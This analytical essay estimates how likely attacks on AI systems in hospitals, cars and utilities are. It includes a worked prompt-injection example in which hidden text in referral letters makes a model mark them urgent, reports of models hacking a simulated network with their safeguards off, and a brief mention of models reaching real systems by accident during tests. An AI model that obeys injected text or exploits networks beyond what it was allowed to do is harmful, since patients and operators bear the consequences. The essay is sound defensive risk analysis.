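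A simple comparison shows when an early fix pays for itself. Let c be its cost per device at the design stage, and q the chance that attackers will use the attack during the device's life. If they do, the maker will have to pay r to fix each device later, and the attack will do harm worth h per device in the meantime. If the early fix would work with probability s, and would then avoid both costs, it is worthwhile when

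c < s × q × (r + h)

Suppose an extra check on road signs costs $10 per car. Without it, an attack would lead to a recall costing $200 per car, and the harm before the recall would average $300 per car. If the check is certain to work, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 2%. If the check has a 50% chance of working, the chance of an attack must be above 4%. These figures are invented, but they show that a maker can have good reason to act on an attack that nobody has yet used and probably never will.

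A defence designed before anyone has seen the real attack may stop the wrong thing, which lowers s. A headline that presents a demonstration as an attack under way makes q look larger than the evidence supports. A utility that believes the headline may spend money on protecting its models when it should have replaced default passwords first. Readers who later learn that nobody was hurt may also ignore the next warning. The Binghamton study supports a useful precaution without such exaggeration. A robotics company can ask who trained the soft prompts it uses and on what data, which takes little effort and makes sense even if no one ever tries the attack.

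## How to estimate the threat now and in the coming years

To decide whether an early fix for an attack is worth its cost, a carmaker or hospital needs to know how likely someone is to use the attack. Past incidents can't be used to estimate this, because there are few of them and attacks that are easy to see are more likely to be recorded. An alternative is to split the threat into factors, estimate each one, and see which ones the answer depends on. The same factors apply to this year and to 2030, but the estimates will differ.

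### Six factors and a worked example

For one kind of attack on one kind of system,

expected successes per year = N × a × m × c × s × u

- N is the number of systems in use, or the number of inputs they handle in a year.
- a is the share of these that an outsider could reach.
- m is the share of those outsiders who have a motive.
- c is the share of people with a motive who choose to attack the AI, when an easier attack might serve the same end.
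- s is the chance that the attack changes what the whole car, hospital process or plant does.
- u is the chance that no person or fail-safe stops the result before it does harm.

Multiplying the result by the average harm per success gives the expected harm. Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier ones, so s should be the success rate of people who would actually choose this attack, and they would probably pick weak targets.

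Suppose a hospital receives 50,000 referral letters a year. A language model marks each one urgent or routine, and a nurse looks over those marked urgent. Someone who wants an earlier appointment could hide an instruction in a letter telling the model to mark it urgent, which would harm the patient who loses that appointment. The numbers are invented, and the last column varies one factor at a time.

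| Factor | Best guess | Plausible range | Successes per year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, letters | 50,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| a, patients able to add text | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| m, of these, willing to cheat | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| c, of these, choosing hidden text | 1% | 0.01% to 20% | 0.001 to 2 |
| s, model marks the letter urgent | 50% | 25% to 90% | 0.05 to 0.18 |
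| u, nurse misses it | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.025 to 0.25 |

The best guesses imply one successful attack per hospital every ten years. If one displaced patient in a hundred came to serious harm, there would be one case of serious harm a year across 1,000 such hospitals.

Doubling any factor doubles the answer, so most of the uncertainty comes from c, which has the widest range. Its highest value is 2,000 times its lowest because nobody knows how many patients who want to jump the queue would use hidden text. They could exaggerate their symptoms instead, which takes no technical knowledge and is hard for a doctor to disprove. Most of the experiments on medical AI measured s or something close to it, but the highest value of s is less than four times its lowest, so even an exact measurement would leave nearly all of the uncertainty in place.

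The hospital would see about one successful attack in 100,000 years if every factor were at its lowest, and about two a week if every factor were at its highest. Neither extreme is likely, but any single figure for this threat relies on a guess, perhaps an implicit one, about c.

The hospital can't do much about c, the most uncertain factor, but it could improve the nurse's check. If the nurse missed 5% of false letters instead of 20%, successful attacks would fall by three-quarters, whatever the value of c.

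The choice of attack could also change quickly. If a website began to offer referral letters already containing the hidden text, c might rise from 1% to 20%, and successful attacks might increase from one every ten years to two a year, with no change in the model. The academics who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts suggest that people will do this when it takes no more effort than typing a sentence.

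For the future, it is often easier to estimate how much each factor will change than to estimate its level:

threat later ÷ threat now = the product of the changes in the six factors

If the number of systems triples, twice as many attackers choose the AI, and better checks halve u, the threat triples (3 × 2 × 0.5). We can calculate this relative change without knowing today's level, but we need today's level to estimate how large the threat will be.

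### How skilled AI has become at breaking in

Someone who wants to alter a scan or a sensor reading usually has to break into a network first, which until recently required a skilled person. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had modelled likely threats and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network with the security company SpecterOps.

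| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, but even that would be far above the older model's success rate of zero.

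The test conditions made hacking easier for the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to hack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team may matter most, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that today's AI attack tools are easy to detect (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A large hospital with round-the-clock monitoring would probably have noticed an intruder within 15 hours, but a small waterworks with one part-time IT employee might not have.

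Zero Energy also simulates an office network, and a utility's machinery normally sits behind further barriers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to get through the institute's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In the real intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, which Dragos investigated, the AI's attempt to log in to the gateway server failed.

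Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems by accident during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

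Few criminals can use a leading model with its safeguards off. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, and remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two such models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at hacking between March and June 2027. But the institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in performance.

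Cheaper hacking raises the factor *a* for attacks that start with a break-in, such as falsifying a scan or a pump's readings. It doesn't change *a* for attacks such as putting a sticker on a road sign or adding a sentence to a referral letter, because anyone could always do those.

### Flaws found and flaws used

Skill in a test matters less if attackers don't use it. One indirect measure of use is the share of recorded software flaws that attackers have exploited. AI has greatly increased the number that researchers and companies record. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, while another tracker gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Attackers had exploited 1,363 of the flaws VulnCheck counted, and the share has stayed at about 1.4%.

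Other counts use different catalogues and periods, so their percentages do not match:

| Who counted | Change in recorded flaws | Change in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos, compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Doubled over the period | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

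The VulnCheck row comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the Talos row from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), and the third row from *Google* (Greig, 2026). Google's figures imply about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 11 in 2025, an increase of two-thirds.

Garrity concluded from the first half of the year that the danger of AI-found flaws had been "overhyped". Attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Attackers were using around 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, as in 2024 and 2025. He added that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up with discovery.

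Exploitation may have risen since mid-2026. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 by mid-November. The 868 added in those four and a half months come to more than 190 a month, up from about 80. If the company counted both periods in the same way, exploitation has more than doubled, and has risen nearly as fast as the number of recorded flaws. Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles.

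Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Very few of these flaws involve deceiving a model. In the first half of 2026, 28 of the 495 were in AI products, such as tools for building models or running AI agents. VulnCheck keeps deliberately vulnerable computers online to watch what attackers do. On those running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, intruders stole passwords, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move further into the network. Garrity reports no attempt to change a model's answers. The intruders had access to the AI software but used it as they would have used any other server, which suggests that c is low, at least among ordinary criminals.

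### More systems, with fewer people checking them

Exposure is rising fastest on the roads. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, when its chief safety officer testified to the Senate. That is a doubling about every seven months. If people had blocked the same share of rides throughout, the number of blocked rides would have risen eightfold even if people had become no more hostile.

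Figures for hospitals are less useful. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of US doctors who used some kind of AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. This covers everything from translation to drafting notes, and does not separate a doctor who occasionally consults a chatbot from a hospital whose model reads every incoming letter. There seems to be no public count of AI agents (language models that can take actions as well as give advice) in utilities. The NCSC expected in 2025 that AI would spread through Britain's critical infrastructure, including places with weak security controls, but that forecast does not show how widely AI is used there now.

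The threat depends as much on what the systems may do without permission as on how many there are. Suppose staff check every output of a model and catch 80% of the false ones, so u is 20%. If half of the hospitals then let the model act without these checks or any other fail-safe, u rises to 100% for them and 60% on average. The threat triples even though no hospital has bought anything new. A forecast based on sales figures would miss this increase, and nobody publishes figures on how many human checks have been dropped.

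### Rules, spare sensors and repairs

Regulators have done more about intrusions into computer systems than about inputs that mislead AI models. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess cyber risks, protect their vehicles against them, watch for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The European Union has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and its own guidance on car cybersecurity is voluntary. The threats listed as examples in Regulation 155 include false satellite-navigation messages, tampering with software and intrusion through the carmaker's servers. They do not include altered road signs, so a carmaker could meet the requirements without testing how its cars respond to such signs.

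Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to give the FDA a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the devices' software. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency also recommended that makers of AI devices consider poisoned training data and deliberately altered inputs. These measures do little to protect the old scanners that hospitals already own.

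Using several kinds of sensor protects a car against some attacks more than others. Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and an attacker has a 30% chance of deceiving each one independently. If the car brakes when any sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker has a 2.7% chance of hiding a pedestrian (0.3³) and a 66% chance of making the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there (1 − 0.7³). Requiring two sensors to agree makes false obstacles harder to create but real ones easier to hide. Waymo's newest design has all three kinds of sensor, while Tesla relies on cameras, so the industry as a whole is not moving towards more redundancy.

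AI may also help people repair software faster. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, says AI allows people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and notes that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But AI is finding flaws much faster than software makers are patching them. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) tracked 1,611 flaws found by AI that had a 90-day disclosure deadline. By 21 July, the software's makers had released only 27 patches. Patches also have to reach the device. A robotaxi that downloads updates overnight gets them within days, but a pump controller may never get them if its owner is afraid to restart it.

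Software patches do little to fix flaws in what a model has learned. For example, updating a hospital's operating system will not stop a language model from following an instruction written in a letter it processes.

### Satellite navigation and the Jeep

Two older attacks started in much the same way as the experiments on AI and then had opposite outcomes. Neither depended on machine learning.

Attacks that researchers demonstrate can become common within years, as happened with false GPS signals. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used them to take control of a small drone, and in 2013 they steered a yacht off course in the same way. In June 2017 navigation equipment on more than 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, later counted 9,883 suspected cases of false signals since early 2016 in and around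 Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. By August 2024, according to the aviation group OPSGROUP, false signals were affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 in January.

C4ADS linked many of the cases to the protection of Russian officials and military sites, and armies later used false navigation signals against drones and missiles in Ukraine and the Middle East. Criminals played little part. The affected ships and airliners used the same signals as the drones, and most were probably not targets.

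In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to break into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway near St Louis when they disabled the transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the phone company Sprint blocked the route the researchers had used.

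In the eleven years since, there seems to have been no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously taking over a moving car remotely. The nearest precedent is from 2010, when a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, who held a grudge, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars through a system meant for people who had fallen behind on their payments. Because the login gave him access, he needed no technical skill. Criminals have attacked the car industry in other ways since 2015. Thieves use electronic tricks to steal parked cars, and a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped its factories for weeks.

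Three differences seem to explain why GPS spoofing spread and the Jeep hack did not. The states that sent false satellite signals had something to protect, whereas nobody has found a way to profit from crashing a stranger's Jeep. One transmitter can mislead every receiver within range. Sprint could close the Jeep's weakness within days, but GPS is harder to fix because ordinary signals carry no proof of origin, and millions of old receivers would not check for one even if it were added.

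Most attacks on driverless cars resemble the Jeep attack. A laser must follow one car at a time, the maker can update the car's software, and the attacker gains little. Prompt injection is more like sending false satellite signals. One planted text can affect every model that reads it, and no update removes the underlying weakness. But states had a strong motive to send false signals, and nobody has yet shown a similar motive for prompt injection in hospitals or utilities.

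States are the most likely source of such a motive. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* takes the figure in its title from a speech by Horne. AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). A war could change m more than any new AI model. An army facing drones that find their targets by camera has good reason to learn how to fool cameras, and those methods might later affect cars, just as signals meant for drones have affected airliners.

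### Low, rising or unknown

People who accept the same facts still disagree about the threat, largely because they pay attention to different factors.

The case for a low threat is that attackers often have an easier way to get what they want, as Raff and colleagues and Smith and Ingram argue. The Jeep's history supports this argument, as does the case of the intruders who broke into LangFlow and only stole passwords. But Smith and Ingram do not conclude that AI is safe, and they say attackers are shifting from conventional goals to manipulating AI's outputs. Their examples mostly show that such manipulation is possible, and VulnCheck's observations from 2026 do not show the shift. The weakness of the case for a low threat is that it describes what attackers choose today. It would fail first where the easier methods stop working, or where a false output is worth more to an attacker than an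 outage.

The NCSC says the threat from AI-assisted attackers is rising fast. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In September, Martin reported no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. On 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it gave no number. It said attacks had become cheaper because of freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers will benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

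All of this concerns attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI systems, and the NCSC says that the weaknesses involved are old and that good basic security would prevent nearly all of the attacks. If every kind of break-in becomes cheaper, it is not obvious that attackers will turn to AI systems. They might, because as costs fall, an attacker's choice depends less on what each attack costs and more on what it earns. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ransomware attempt costs $5,000 and earns $60,000 on average, while secretly altering a utility's demand forecast costs a fraudster $50,000 in expert work and earns $80,000. Ransomware is more profitable at those costs, but altering the forecast would be more profitable if both costs fell close to zero.

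| Profit per attempt | Ransomware | Altered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At today's cost | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| If AI cuts both costs by 90% | $59,500 | $75,000 |

The attacker would switch to attacking AI even though AI had made both attacks cheaper by the same percentage. This happens only if the attack on AI brings in more money than the other attack, which extortion with altered scans probably would not. This reasoning also assumes that AI is as good at studying a particular model and its data as it is at breaking into networks, which the Zero Energy test did not measure.

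Others think nobody can know how large the threat is. Their best support comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who describe a series of filters between an incident and the public record. On this view, the absence of falsified scans from the record tells us almost nothing, and VulnCheck's and the NCSC's figures can't help because they count break-ins and flaws. The argument is hard to fault for altered scans and forecasts, though not knowing the size of a threat is no reason to assume it is high. The argument is much weaker for traffic cones on robotaxis, and for any attack that causes a blackout or a cluster of deaths.

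Each position would become more or less credible if certain things happened:

| Position | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Low, because easier attacks exist | Intruders keep getting into AI software and leave the models' outputs alone | A criminal group repeatedly alters outputs for money, or organisations with good basic security start to report attacks on their AI |
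| Rising fast, because AI cuts costs | Models succeed against networks with active defenders, open-weight models match them within months, and criminals sell ready-made attacks on particular AI products | The rise since September levels off as organisations fix old weaknesses, or AI agents keep failing to reach control systems |
| Unknown, because detection is poor | An audit finds tampering that nobody had noticed for months | Large random audits find nothing, which would put a real upper limit on the rate, or mandatory reports of near misses turn up few attacks |

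Evidence about how hard attacks are to carry out will probably arrive before evidence about whether they are happening. The AI Security Institute tests new models every few months, and security companies count exploited flaws continuously, but no hospital is known to audit its scans for tampering. Over the next year, the published figures could therefore make the threat to AI systems seem to rise quickly even if nobody attacks one. A few hospitals and utilities could correct this by running the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend and publishing all the results, including those that find nothing.
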